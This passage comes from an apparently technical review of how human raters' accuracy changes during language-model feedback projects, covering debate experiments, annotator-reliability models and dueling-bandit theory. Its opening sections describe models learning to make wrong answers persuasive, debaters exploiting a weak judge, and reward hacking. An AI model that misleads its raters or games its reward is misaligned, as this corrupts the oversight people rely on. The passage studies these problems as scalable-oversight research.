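A further difficulty for raters of language models is that a model can learn to make a wrong answer convincing. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) give some idea of how much this matters. In both experiments, judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read. In a debate, two experts who had read the story argued for opposite answers. In a "consultancy", a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a rater must judge a knowledgeable model without help.

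Skilled consultants fooled judges much more often. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time, while the 2023 version of the language model GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. GPT-4's attempts were often so clumsy that judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

Khan and colleagues varied a model's persuasiveness more directly. They had it write several arguments, up to 32 in some versions, and used the one that another model rated most convincing. As consultants became more persuasive, judges became less accurate, because persuasion helped the wrong answers more than the right ones. In debates, however, accuracy rose with the debaters' skill. These judges were language models, now several generations old, so the result is only suggestive about people. The researchers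 also tested a few consultants of different strength on human judges, and the weaker ones were less persuasive.

If a model becomes more persuasive during training, raters would have to improve just to stay as accurate as they were. Suppose its wrong answers fool raters 13% of the time at first and would fool them 40% of the time by the end if the raters didn't improve. Even a large improvement from practice, one that prevented a third of those later errors, would leave raters fooled 27% of the time, about twice as often as at the start.

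Training a model through debate might prevent some of this, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent experiments. Wells and others found that debate training with a weaker language model as judge raised accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and others found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model gets high scores without doing what its developers wanted.

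### Did the judges get better with practice?

The debate experiments lasted for months and had correct answers to score the judges against, so they could have shown whether people improve at this kind of judgement. Michael and colleagues gave their judges many chances to learn. From February to August 2023, 19 people, most of them competitive student debaters, took turns debating and judging. They saw the correct answer after every debate, competed on a leaderboard, and had regular feedback sessions to discuss the debates that had gone wrong.

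The participants worked out tactics, advising judges, for example, to press a consultant for more evidence, to ask for the text around a quotation, and not to trust an expert just for being responsive. Judges also had room to improve, since in a third of the mistaken debate judgements they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, which gave the experts no chance to respond. But Michael and colleagues report accuracy for the whole period (84% in debates between people and 74% in consultancies), not by month or session.

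Accuracy by month would be hard to interpret anyway, because the participants changed and differed greatly in skill. The two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. The other judges must have averaged about 79% on the remaining 118. If the best two had judged only in the second half of the project, accuracy would have risen from 79% in the first half to 89% in the second, even if no judge had improved. The debaters were also gaining experience, so the judges' task may have changed.

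Following each judge separately would avoid the first problem, but 154 debates are too few to show a modest gain. Even simply comparing the first half of the debates with the second could reliably detect only a change of about 17 percentage points or more.

Timing also affects the comparison between debate and consultancy. Consultancies began only in June, when some judges had been practising on debates for months. If that practice carried over to consultancy, the 10-point advantage of debate is an underestimate. But the judges were new to consultancy and may have done worse at it for that reason, which would make the advantage an overestimate. The researchers adjusted for who was judging, but not for how much practice each judge had had. After that adjustment, the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

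Khan and colleagues gave their judges no feedback after the initial training, to reduce learning effects. They had recruited and trained 30 people, then kept the 21 whose judgements agreed best with others' and who gave the best explanations. These judges assessed seven batches of questions over five weeks and a final batch of 47 questions over another four weeks.

Accuracy in debates with a fixed transcript ranged from 86% to 92% across these batches. Some batches had only 16 questions, so chance and differences in difficulty could easily produce a range that wide. The researchers also changed the models, their instructions and the length of the arguments from one batch to the next.

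The results from all eight batches together were similar to those from the final batch alone, which supplied 29% of the judgements. This is evidence against a large improvement, because if the judges had been 10 points less accurate in the earlier batches, the combined figure would have been about 7 points below the final one. Changes to the debates could still have hidden an improvement, particularly if the later debates were harder to judge.

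An extra experiment suggests that the material judges are given can affect their accuracy more than practice does. It began in January 2024, after the other batches, and used debaters based on two weaker models. Judges were less accurate than in any of the earlier debates, apparently because the weaker debaters argued less well for the right answer. The drop could be mistaken for judge fatigue if only the dates and scores were considered.

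The test phase may contain better evidence than the published averages. It produced 953 judgements, of which 161 were wrong. If each person judged the questions in random order and the records include that order, researchers could compare each judge's earlier and later work. With that many judgements, they could reliably detect an average change of about 7 points. A lack of improvement wouldn't be surprising, though, since nobody told the judges which answers were right.

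Carro and colleagues measured how much a debate helps a person with the question at hand. Each participant judged only one debate, so the results can't show whether judgement improves over time. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of an AI model, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

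In another version, the second question was about a related point that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0). If confirmed, this would be the more important result for a training project, because raters who learn only about the item in front of them will be no better prepared for the next one.

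### If raters ask a language model

Labels could also change during a project because raters stop making the judgements themselves. A tired rater can paste two answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. This would probably make the rater faster and more consistent, and possibly more accurate, so the project's usual measures would all improve.

The combined labels could still get worse. Suppose five raters are each 75% accurate and make independent errors. Any two of them agree on 62.5% of pairs, and their majority vote is right 90% of the time. If all five then start copying the same chatbot, which is 80% accurate, each rater improves by 5 points and their agreement rises to 100%, but the accuracy of the majority vote falls to 80% because they all make the same mistakes.

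Ordinary gold items wouldn't expose raters who let a chatbot do their work, since the chatbot would score better on them than the raters did. A developer would need items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong and people usually get right. A sudden rise in errors on those items, together with a rise in agreement on everything else, would suggest that the raters had started using chatbots.

The project would then be training its model on another model's preferences while recording them as human. Many developers already use AI feedback openly, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. So when a new model is better than the last, outsiders can't assume that better human feedback was the reason.

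## How can a model of human feedback allow for changing quality?

If developers record who made each judgement and when, they can use those records to decide how much to trust each label. The simplest methods estimate a single reliability for each rater over the whole project, so they work better for raters whose reliability stays constant than for raters who improve.

### One reliability for the whole project

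In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating raters' error rates without gold items. It describes each rater with a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label for each correct answer. For a yes-or-no question, the table might show that a rater says yes to 90% of the items where yes is correct and to 20% of those where it isn't. The method starts with a provisional answer for every item, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's table by comparing their labels with these answers. It then updates the answers, giving more weight to more reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing.

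This requires several labels per item, because the method learns about raters from their disagreements. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, remove that requirement by comparing each rater's labels with the predictions of the language model they are training. Their formula is:

P(rater gives label y) = e·P(y) + (1 − e)/K

P(y) is the language model's probability for label y, K is the number of possible labels, and e is the rater's expertise, from 0 to 1. A rater with e = 1 chooses labels with exactly the model's probabilities, and one with e = 0 guesses at random. Training adjusts the language model and every rater's e together to maximise the probability of the observed labels. If a rater often disagrees with the predictions that best fit everyone else's labels, their e falls and their labels influence the model less.

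On three datasets with real crowd labels, the method beat every alternative in all 12 comparisons, outperforming the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The largest gain was in identifying personal attacks, where a model trained on one label per comment reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% after ordinary training. But Ghiasvand and colleagues built each pool from the annotators who agreed most and least with the gold labels, leaving out everyone in between, so an ordinary project would probably gain less. On a fourth dataset, whose trained raters were all about equally good, the method made almost no difference.

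Suppose a rater labels 1,000 items at 65% accuracy and the next 1,000 at 80%. Both methods would estimate the rater's accuracy at about 72.5% for the whole period, which is too high for the early labels and too low for the later ones. If a second rater is 75% accurate throughout, a method with fixed reliabilities will always use the second rater's label when the two disagree, so its answers will be 75% accurate. A method that tracked the improvement would use the first rater's labels for the second 1,000 items and be 80% accurate on them.

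### What is a more accurate label worth?

Suppose raters answer yes-or-no questions with accuracy p, whichever answer is correct. If a share q of the items deserve a yes, the raters will say yes to a share

r = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

When q rises by 10 percentage points, r rises by 3 points if the raters are 65% accurate and by 6 points if they are 80% accurate. The later labels therefore carry twice the signal. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so doubling the signal is worth as much as quadrupling the number of labels. The information in a label is roughly proportional to (2p − 1)², which is 0.09 at 65% accuracy and 0.36 at 80%. If half the items deserve a yes, we can estimate that share with a standard error of about 8 points from either 400 labels at 65% accuracy or 100 at 80%.

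The number of less accurate labels needed to match one more accurate label depends on what the labels are for. If nearly all the items have the same correct answer, one label at 80% accuracy is worth almost six at 65%. If a majority vote decides a single item, it takes seven independent raters at 65% to match one at 80%.

In the example of the improving rater, the later 1,000 labels contain 80% of the information. The best weighted average gives each later label twice the weight of an earlier one, rather than four times, because it carries only twice the signal with about the same amount of noise.

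Choosing the best weights makes only a modest difference here. A developer who counts all 2,000 labels equally keeps 90% of the information that the best weighting would extract, while one who discards the early labels keeps 80%. Weighting matters more if the rater begins by guessing. If the rater were 50% accurate on the first 1,000 items and 80% accurate on the rest, equal weights would keep only half the information, and discarding the early labels would lose none.

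These calculations assume that raters' errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. If a rater improves from 65% to 80% accuracy but the remaining errors all favour longer answers, giving the later labels more weight will also strengthen the bias.

### Letting reliability change

*A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) represents an annotator's behaviour very generally, as a set of probabilities that can depend on both the question and the time. Nobody could estimate all these probabilities from ordinary data, because an annotator usually answers each question only once. Practical models therefore need an assumption about how quality changes.

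A cautious assumption is that an annotator's accuracy changes only slightly from one label to the next. *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) uses a particle filter to track these changes. The filter keeps many guesses about an annotator's current accuracy and moves each one slightly at random before the next label. It then gives more weight to the guesses that best fit the new evidence. The system uses these estimates to choose which annotators to ask next.

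Suppose the filter starts with 60%, 70% and 80% as equally likely values for an annotator's accuracy. If the annotator gets the next item right, the average estimate rises only from 70% to 71%. Because a single answer contains so little information, a filter that reacts quickly will mostly follow random variation, while one that reacts slowly will lag behind a real improvement. To be reasonably sure that an annotator's accuracy has risen from 65% to 80%, we would need about 100 checked labels from before the change and 100 from after it.

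Donmez and colleagues report that their system tracked annotators' accuracy well without gold items and produced better labels than a majority vote of all annotators on every item. However, Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, point out that the evidence came entirely from simulations. They also object that the filter makes the same fixed assumptions about change for every worker, although real workers show different patterns.

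To illustrate these differences, Jung and colleagues imagine two workers who each get five of ten items right. Alice alternates between right and wrong answers, while Bob makes most of his mistakes early and gets the last four right. Their overall accuracy is the same, but Bob looks like a better choice for the next item. Jung and colleagues capture such patterns with a time-series model:

x(t) = c + φ·x(t − 1) + random noise

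Here x is the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the model estimates c and φ separately for each worker. φ determines how much of one item's x carries over to the next, and a negative φ makes accuracy alternate, as Alice's does. If φ is between −1 and 1, accuracy settles around the level where x = c/(1 − φ). With c = 0 and φ = 1, the formula becomes the random movement that Donmez and colleagues assumed.

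A rater whose accuracy starts at 65% and moves towards 80% might have φ = 0.98 and c = 0.028. Without the noise, their accuracy would reach 73% after 34 items and 78% after 100. The log-odds follow an exponential learning curve, so the model can represent decline and also gradual learning in which the error rate levels off above zero.

Jung and colleagues tested their model on 63 crowd workers who had judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. They report that the model predicted the next label better than running accuracy, the share of all past answers that were right. Running accuracy is slow to reflect improvement. If a rater labels 500 items at 65% accuracy and then improves to 80%, their running accuracy after another 100 items is only 67.5%.

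The time-series model needs a record of which past answers were right, but real projects have few gold items to check them against. Jung and Lease's *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision* compares using these items only for initial training with using them for periodic updates. If raters may improve, a project should save some gold items for later, because early ones can't show how much they have learned since.

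In *Temporal-aware Language Representation Learning From Crowdsourced Labels*, Hao, Zhai and colleagues (2021) weight labels without using gold items. They give a label more weight if it matches the labels the worker gave to similar items among the last few they saw. They report that this method outperformed a wide range of others on four real datasets. But like any check of self-consistency, it would favour a worker who kept applying a mistaken rule over one who had just corrected it.

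Changes outside the rater can also affect these estimates. In *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions*, Yin and Chen note that quality can change through learning, boredom or changes in what a project pays, so they include pay in their models. If a project introduced a bonus halfway through, a model without pay data might mistake the extra effort for learning.

### Modelling the learning itself

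Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from tutoring software, assumes that a person either knows a skill or doesn't. The usual version has four parameters: the chance that the person knew the skill at the start, the chance of learning it at each step, the chance of answering correctly without knowing it, and the chance of answering incorrectly despite knowing it. The method suits a rater who suddenly grasps a confusing guideline.

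Suppose raters are 65% accurate before they understand the guideline and 80% accurate afterwards, and each item gives those who don't yet understand it a 2% chance of doing so. We think there is a 20% chance that a particular rater already understands it. If they get the next item right, Bayes' rule raises this to

0.20 × 0.80 / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.65) = 23.5%

If the labeller gets the item wrong, the probability that they understand the guideline falls from 20% to 12.5%. The model then adds the chance that they learned from the item, which gives 14.3% after a wrong answer or 25.1% after a correct one. People who don't understand the guideline are often right too, so even ten correct answers in a row would raise the initial 20% only to about 67%, before allowing for any learning.

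The usual version doesn't allow forgetting, so it can't properly account for a rater who gets tired or returns to an old habit. It also requires data on which answers were right, and it would represent learning several guidelines at different times as a single step.

For comparisons between two answers, a developer could instead let choice sharpness, β, grow with the number of comparisons a rater has made:

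β(n) = β_final − (β_final − β_start)·e^(−λn)

If one answer is better by 1 unit of value, a rater chooses it 65% of the time at β = 0.62 and 80% of the time at β = 1.39. The developer could estimate how β rises over time while training the reward model, so that later choices count as stronger evidence. Each rater would need their own starting and final β, because a single curve for all raters could make a selection effect look like learning.

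This formula allows only smooth change in one direction, so it would miss a temporary drop in quality, such as a labeller's bad afternoon. A developer could add random movement around the curve, but the extra flexibility would require more data. The formula also has a problem that more data of the same kind can't solve.

### Better raters or clearer choices?

Comparisons reveal only the product of β and the gap in value. If raters choose correctly on 65% of pairs in January and 80% in May, that product has risen from 0.62 to 1.39. All three explanations in the table fit these figures exactly.

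| Explanation | β in January | β in May | Gap in January | Gap in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters improved | 0.62 | 1.39 | 1 | 1 |
| Choices became clearer | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 1.39 |
| Raters improved a lot, but choices became harder | 0.62 | 2.77 | 1 | 0.5 |

Fixing β at 1 in a reward model means always assuming the second explanation. If the raters had improved, the model would exaggerate the differences in value between later answers relative to those between earlier ones.

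The same problem affects comparisons between versions of an AI model. Suppose new raters prefer version 1 to a set of reference answers 65% of the time, and months later the same raters, now practised, prefer version 5 to the same reference answers 80% of the time. Version 5 may be much better than version 1, or the raters may have become better at noticing an advantage that both versions have over the reference answers. No amount of extra data will show which explanation is right if only new raters judge version 1 and only practised raters judge version 5.

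The developer could find out by asking the practised raters to judge a random sample of version 1's answers that they hadn't seen. If they prefer version 1 to the reference answers 65% of the time, version 5 accounts for the whole rise. If they prefer it 80% of the time, the raters account for the whole rise. A result of 73% would mean β had grown by a factor of about 1.6 and the advantage over the reference answers by a factor of about 1.4.

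These two factors predict that new raters would prefer version 5 about 70% of the time. The developer could test this by recruiting all the raters at the beginning and randomly choosing some to start later, which would keep the two groups comparable. If the late starters preferred version 5 at a rate far from 70%, a single β and a single gap would not be enough to describe the change.

Within a project, the developer can serve the same purpose by holding back some early pairs and giving them to raters later. If a rater chose correctly on 65% of 200 pairs at first and on 80% of 200 similar, held-back pairs later, the increase in log-odds would be more than three times its standard error.

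A similar problem affects the method that Ghiasvand and colleagues use for labels. Their formula is equivalent to

P(rater gives label y) = 1/K + e·(P(y) − 1/K)

so a rater's expertise multiplies the language model's confidence. On a yes-or-no item, a rater with e = 0.9 and a model that is 80% sure of yes give the same 77% chance of a yes as a rater with e = 0.54 and a model that is completely sure. Many labels from different raters can show who is more reliable than whom, but they provide much weaker evidence about how reliable anyone is.

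The results in *REALM* fit this. In tests with three simulated annotators, the method always ranked them correctly by expertise, but on questions with two possible answers it estimated an expertise of only 0.28 for an annotator who was 90% accurate, when the correct value by the formula is 0.8. If expertise were estimated separately for each month, a rise in e could therefore reflect a change in the language model's confidence as well as an improvement in the rater.

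### Deciding when to ask a person

A model of changing quality can also help decide who should answer. In "learning to defer", an AI classifier answers some items and passes the rest to a person. The best rule is to pass an item on whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Suppose a person improves from 65% to 80% accuracy. If the classifier has a 70% chance of being right about an item, it should answer at first, and the person should answer after improving. If the classifier has a 90% chance of being right, it should answer both before and after the person improves.

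Mou and colleagues built two systems that allow for changes in the person's accuracy. One learned a separate rule for each position in a sequence of 50 pictures. The other used a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one picture to the next, and also received the person's most recent result. This result could be several pictures old, because the system receives the person's answer only when it passes a picture to them.

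The main tests used simulated experts. For each picture, a program gave the right answer with a probability that depended only on the picture's position in the sequence. This probability followed the accuracy curve of one of three crowd workers whose performance had changed during a session. The table shows how often the combined system of classifier and simulated expert was right.

| Pattern in the worker's accuracy | Rule that ignores time | Separate rule for each position | Recurrent network |
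|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp decline late in the session | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Brief lapse and full recovery | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Early improvement, then decline and partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

Most of the gain came from learning each expert's usual pattern in advance. Even without the expert's past answers, the recurrent network beat the rule that ignored time by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points. The past answers added at most 0.36 points. They helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, adding as much as 0.58 points when accuracy temporarily fell 15 points below the usual curve.

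Mou and colleagues also replaced the simulated answers with the three workers' real ones, and the recurrent network's gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The smallest gain could easily be due to chance, since each worker had labelled only 200 pictures. The test was also easier than it appears, because the researchers had used the same 200 answers to estimate the accuracy curve they trained the system on. The test shows that the method can use a known pattern, but a developer would need to predict how someone will change before that person has given their later answers.

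In a test on chest X-rays, the simulated expert's fatigue followed the trainee radiologists' pattern over a week, exaggerated so that it would affect decisions. Allowing for changes within each day raised the system's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84. AUROC measures how well a system separates patients with a condition from those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Only one experiment involved steady improvement. A simulated expert labelled sequences of ten tweets as hate speech, merely offensive or neither, and its accuracy followed a power-law practice curve. Accuracy began at 65%, reached 80% on the second tweet and passed the classifier's accuracy of about 88% on the fourth. The recurrent network raised the whole system's accuracy from 93.0% to 93.9%. Mou and colleagues chose this curve as a test case and didn't fit it to any real person. If someone took 500 tweets to improve by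 15 points, their accuracy would change far too little over ten tweets for such a system to benefit.

The recurrent network can do worse than a rule that ignores time when an expert improves unexpectedly. One test added ten pictures to the 50-picture sequences used in training. When the expert based on the worker who had lapsed and recovered became 10 points more accurate on the extra pictures, the network did 0.5 points worse than the rule that ignored time. The system with a separate rule for each position reused its last rule on those pictures and stayed 0.8 points ahead of the rule that ignored time.

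The system may also never consult a person who starts out less accurate than the classifier. If the person is 65% accurate and the classifier's confidence never falls below 70%, every item will go to the classifier. The person might learn elsewhere and reach 80%, but the system would have no answers from them to show the improvement. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally giving the person an item to check their accuracy. Some of those items would get worse answers than the classifier could have given, which may be unacceptable if the items are X-rays.

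## What does a learning algorithm gain when feedback improves?

A music app has to suggest songs while it is still learning what a user likes, and each poor suggestion makes the user's experience worse. Theorists model this kind of problem as a dueling bandit. In each round, an algorithm offers two options and receives only the user's choice between them. Its regret is the total value lost because the options it offered were worse than the best one available. If users' choices become more accurate with practice, the problem should become easier, and Cheng and colleagues worked out by how much.

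### A limit on bias that falls over time

In their model, d numbers describe each option, such as a song's tempo and loudness. Value has a single peak, which is the user's favourite. In round t, the user chooses option a over option b with probability

P = σ(u(a) − u(b) + c_t), where |c_t| ≤ C·t^(ρ−1)

σ is a curve that turns a difference in value into a probability, such as the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model. The bias c_t can favour either option and can depend on the pair, the user's true preferences and everything that has happened so far. Only its size is limited. The imperfection rate ρ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how slowly that limit falls. At ρ = 0.5, the limit halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. At ρ = 0.8, it halves only when the number of rounds grows 32-fold, and at ρ = 1 it never falls.

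Cheng and colleagues prove that any algorithm has some problem on which its regret after T rounds is at least of order d·max(√T, T^ρ). The table omits d and other constants and sets C to 1.

| ρ | Most bias allowed in round 100 | Most bias allowed in round 10,000 | Order of regret after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.0006 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1,600 |
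| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

Regret is the same at ρ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5 because even an unbiased user makes random errors. When two options are nearly equal in value, the user's choice between them is nearly random, so the algorithm needs many choices to find the better one. This leads to regret of about √T regardless of the bias. Faster improvement therefore helps the algorithm only until ρ reaches 0.5.

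When ρ is above 0.5, slow improvement in feedback greatly increases the number of rounds an algorithm needs to reach a low average loss. At ρ = 0.5, the average loss per round falls to about 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. At ρ = 0.8, reaching the same loss takes 10 billion rounds by the same formula.

### Why it doesn't help to know ρ

The lower bound holds even if the algorithm knows ρ in advance. Suppose a chatbot's answers vary only in length, T = 10,000 and ρ = 0.8, so the bias in the last round can be at most 0.16. A user values the longest answer 0.16 more than the shortest, or the reverse, and value changes steadily in between. A bias of 0.16 or less can cancel either preference exactly, so the user chooses at random from every pair.

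The algorithm then receives the same coin-toss feedback in both cases. Whatever lengths it offers, its loss averaged over the two cases is 0.16 per round, or about 1,600 in total. If it knew ρ, it could infer that a bias of this size was possible, but not which preference the bias had obscured.

This example follows Cheng and colleagues' proof for options whose value changes linearly, and their proof for a single peak uses a similar method. The factor of d seems less secure than the rest of the result, because the proofs cancel the effect of one feature at a time, and cancelling the effects of d features at once could require a bias up to d times as large.

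The user in the example never improves, and their constant bias is small enough to meet even the last round's limit. The model limits the bias in each round but doesn't require it to shrink. So the lower bound doesn't settle whether an algorithm could do better with a person whose bias fell along a known curve. The algorithm might be able to estimate that bias and subtract it, much as a statistical model can estimate a rater's changing reliability.

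### The price of guessing wrong

Cheng and colleagues also designed an algorithm, RoSMID, whose regret matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. It keeps a best guess at the user's favourite option. In each round it offers that option and a nearby one in a random direction, uses the choice to estimate which way value increases, and moves its guess a small step that way. The learning rate, which sets the step size, depends on ρ. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the rate for ρ = 0.8 is about a sixteenth of the rate for ρ = 0.5, so that biased choices can't move the guess as far in the wrong direction.

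RoSMID's learning rate depends on ρ, which a developer usually won't know. Cheng and colleagues therefore analysed a version whose learning rate can be set without knowing how much bias to expect. The developer picks a level of caution s, from 0.5 up to but not including 1, and the learning rate shrinks in proportion to T^(−s). If the total bias is of order T^ρ, regret is at most of order T^s or T^((1−s)/2 + ρ), whichever is larger.

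At s = 0.5, regret over T = 10,000 rounds is of order 100 when feedback is unbiased. The algorithm's average loss per round still falls towards zero if total bias is below order T^0.75, or 1,000. At s = 0.8 it can tolerate nearly four times as much bias, but on some problems its regret is of order 1,600 even if the user has no bias. A developer who expects feedback to improve more than it does may end up with an algorithm that never settles on the best option, while expecting too little improvement makes learning slower than necessary.

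The researchers' simulations agree with these results. They ran each setting five times, for 100,000 rounds per run, with options described by five numbers. For values of ρ from 0.5 to 1, RoSMID's regret was growing more slowly than T^ρ by the end of the run. They estimated this from only the last 1% of rounds, so it is weak evidence about the earlier ones. When the algorithm didn't know ρ, a caution level of 0.8 failed at ρ = 0.95, as the theory predicts, with regret growing in proportion to the number of rounds. A program generated all the choices and all the bias, so the simulations test the mathematics, but not the assumption that people improve.

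### Is shrinking bias easier to handle than other kinds?

Other researchers have studied feedback that someone corrupts on purpose. *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) addresses malicious users of recommendation systems. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2025) considers an adversary who reverses people's choices to push a language model towards harmful outputs. These adversaries can act at any time and reverse any choice they attack. A bias of 0.16, by contrast, raises the probability of choosing one of two equal options only from 50% to 54%.

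Cheng and colleagues' lower bound has the same order as earlier lower bounds for arbitrarily corrupted feedback with the same total amount of corruption. They take this as a hint that learning from people who improve may be no easier than learning from arbitrarily corrupted feedback, even though we might expect gradually fading bias to be much easier to learn from.

They call it a hint rather than a firm claim because the problems differ. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm chooses from a fixed list of options, and Di and colleagues assume that value is linear, while the main results for improving users concern a continuous range of options with a single peak. The earlier bounds therefore don't apply directly to that setting.

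RoSMID's guarantees give some reason to think that fading helps. Suppose the developer knows that the total bias is of order T^0.7. If the bias fades as the model requires, regret over 10,000 rounds is at most of order 630. If the same total bias can occur at any time, the best choice of s is 0.8, and the bound rises to order 1,600.

The difference comes from how the algorithm searches. As it closes in on the user's favourite, it offers pairs that are closer in value, so a bias of a given size distorts the choice more. A fading bias is weakest in these late rounds, while an adversary could save all its distortion for them. But 1,600 is only an upper limit on regret, and Cheng and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or proof could bring it down to 630.

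### From learning curves to ρ

If a person's bias follows a power curve with no floor, B·t^(−α), then ρ = 1 − α. With α = 0.5, ρ is 0.5 and regret is as low as random error allows. With α = 0.2, ρ is 0.8. An exponential curve with no floor eventually falls faster than any power curve, so it also gives regret of order √T. The long debate over which formula best describes improvement with practice therefore matters here only if improvement is slow.

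A floor on the bias matters much more. If some bias remains however much the person practises, no value of ρ below 1 can describe it for ever. A lasting bias of size A can increase regret by up to about A per round, or A·T over T rounds, which overtakes √T after roughly 1/A² rounds. A bias of 0.1 would start to dominate after about 100 rounds and a bias of 0.01 after about 10,000, so an app with a few hundred choices per user could ignore the smaller one.

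Lasting random error has a different effect, because the choice model already accounts for it. An algorithm can still achieve regret of order √T with a user who picks the better of two options 73% of the time and never improves, as long as the mistakes aren't systematically biased. Less random error would lower the regret but wouldn't change how it grows with T.

So we can't work out ρ from an ordinary learning curve for error rates. A rater whose error rate levels off at 10% has ρ = 1 if those errors all favour longer answers, but not if they are random. The studies of annotators mostly report accuracy or agreement, which combine biased and random errors. The 13-week meme project comes closest to separating them, since its annotators kept overlooking common persuasion techniques to the end. That looks more like a lasting bias than random error, although they were labelling passages rather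 than choosing between options.

### One user or many raters

In the model, t counts rounds with a single user. That suits an app someone uses every day for years, but a rating project has many people who each start from the beginning.

Suppose 100 raters make 100 comparisons each, and each rater's bias after n comparisons is n^(−0.5), always in favour of longer answers. Each rater improves at the rate ρ = 0.5. The average bias over the 10,000 comparisons is 0.19, compared with 0.02 if one person had made them all. If the project grows by hiring more people to do 100 comparisons each, the average stays at 0.19, so ρ is 1 for the project as a whole even though every rater improves. Keeping the same raters for longer would lower the average.

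The average would also be lower if some raters favoured long answers and others favoured short ones, so the damage comes from mistakes that beginners tend to share.

Regret is also a better measure for an app than for a rating project. The app's users have to put up with every bad song it plays them. Raters are paid to read bad answers, so a developer cares mainly about the final model and can throw away each rater's early comparisons if they are too biased. This doesn't remove the bias that raters still have when the project finishes.

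### Where the assumption comes from

Cheng and colleagues say that four works all found that imperfection decays over time. Two of the works study how people explore, and the other two are theoretical.

*Should I stay or should I go?* (Cohen, McClure and Yu, 2007) discusses how the brain balances trying new alternatives against sticking with a good one, and points out that many decisions call for re-evaluation and further exploration. Someone who has settled on a favourite may therefore start experimenting again, contrary to the model's assumption that experimentation declines steadily.

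Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, had people choose between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random*, a later study with the same task, explains that each game began with four forced plays, split two and two or one and three between the machines, before people chose freely. Some games allowed one free choice and others six, as *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* describes. Learning about the machines is useless when only one choice is left, but when there are six, trying the less familiar machine can improve later choices.

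The experiment therefore compares games with short and long futures, not people's early and late performance. Wilson and colleagues conclude that people can control how variable their choices are and use this to explore. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* also reports that people can make their choices noisier when it benefits them. Some choices that look like errors may therefore be useful exploration. A user with a long future ahead might choose erratically at first and settle down later without getting better at judging.

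*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018), one of the two theoretical works, models people who arrive one after another. A recommendation system shows each newcomer what some earlier people chose and how those choices turned out. Later arrivals can choose better because they have more of other people's experience to use. This is closer to giving new raters a record of past decisions than to one rater improving with practice.

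Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, do model one person who learns, but they assume the learning and test their algorithm only on synthetic data. The user doesn't know their own tastes and estimates them from items they have already tried. A number γ, between 0 and 0.5, measures how slowly the estimates improve. It would be close to 0 for a user who made the best statistical use of their experience, and at 0.5 the user might never learn. The algorithm's regret is at most of order d²·T^(1/2 + γ), apart from logarithmic factors. In Cheng and colleagues' terms, ρ = 1/2 + γ.

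Yao and colleagues also cite both exploration papers, but as evidence that people explore when they are uncertain, which is a safer reading.

Two features of Yao and colleagues' model make it hard to apply to raters. The first is that users improve only on items like those they have tried, not simply with time. Someone who wrongly thinks they dislike jazz will turn it down and never discover the mistake. Yao and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle in which biased past recommendations lead to biased choices, which bias the next recommendations. Similarly, a rater who has compared 1,000 pairs of poems may still be a beginner at comparing computer code.

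The second is that users find out how good each choice was by listening to the song or eating the meal. By contrast, a rater who chooses between two answers about back pain never learns which advice would have worked.

An algorithm can need many recommendations to learn from users, even when they see the results of their choices. In an earlier paper on a similar problem, *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021), the algorithm observes only whether a user accepts or rejects each recommendation, while the user's opinion of an item changes with experience. To find the best item with probability 1 − δ, it needs at most on the order of 1/δ recommendations, so going from 99% to 99.9% confidence multiplies this bound by ten. In standard bandit problems, where the algorithm observes the payoffs directly, the number typically grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, and the same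 step would increase it by only about half.

### When a learner's mistakes are useful

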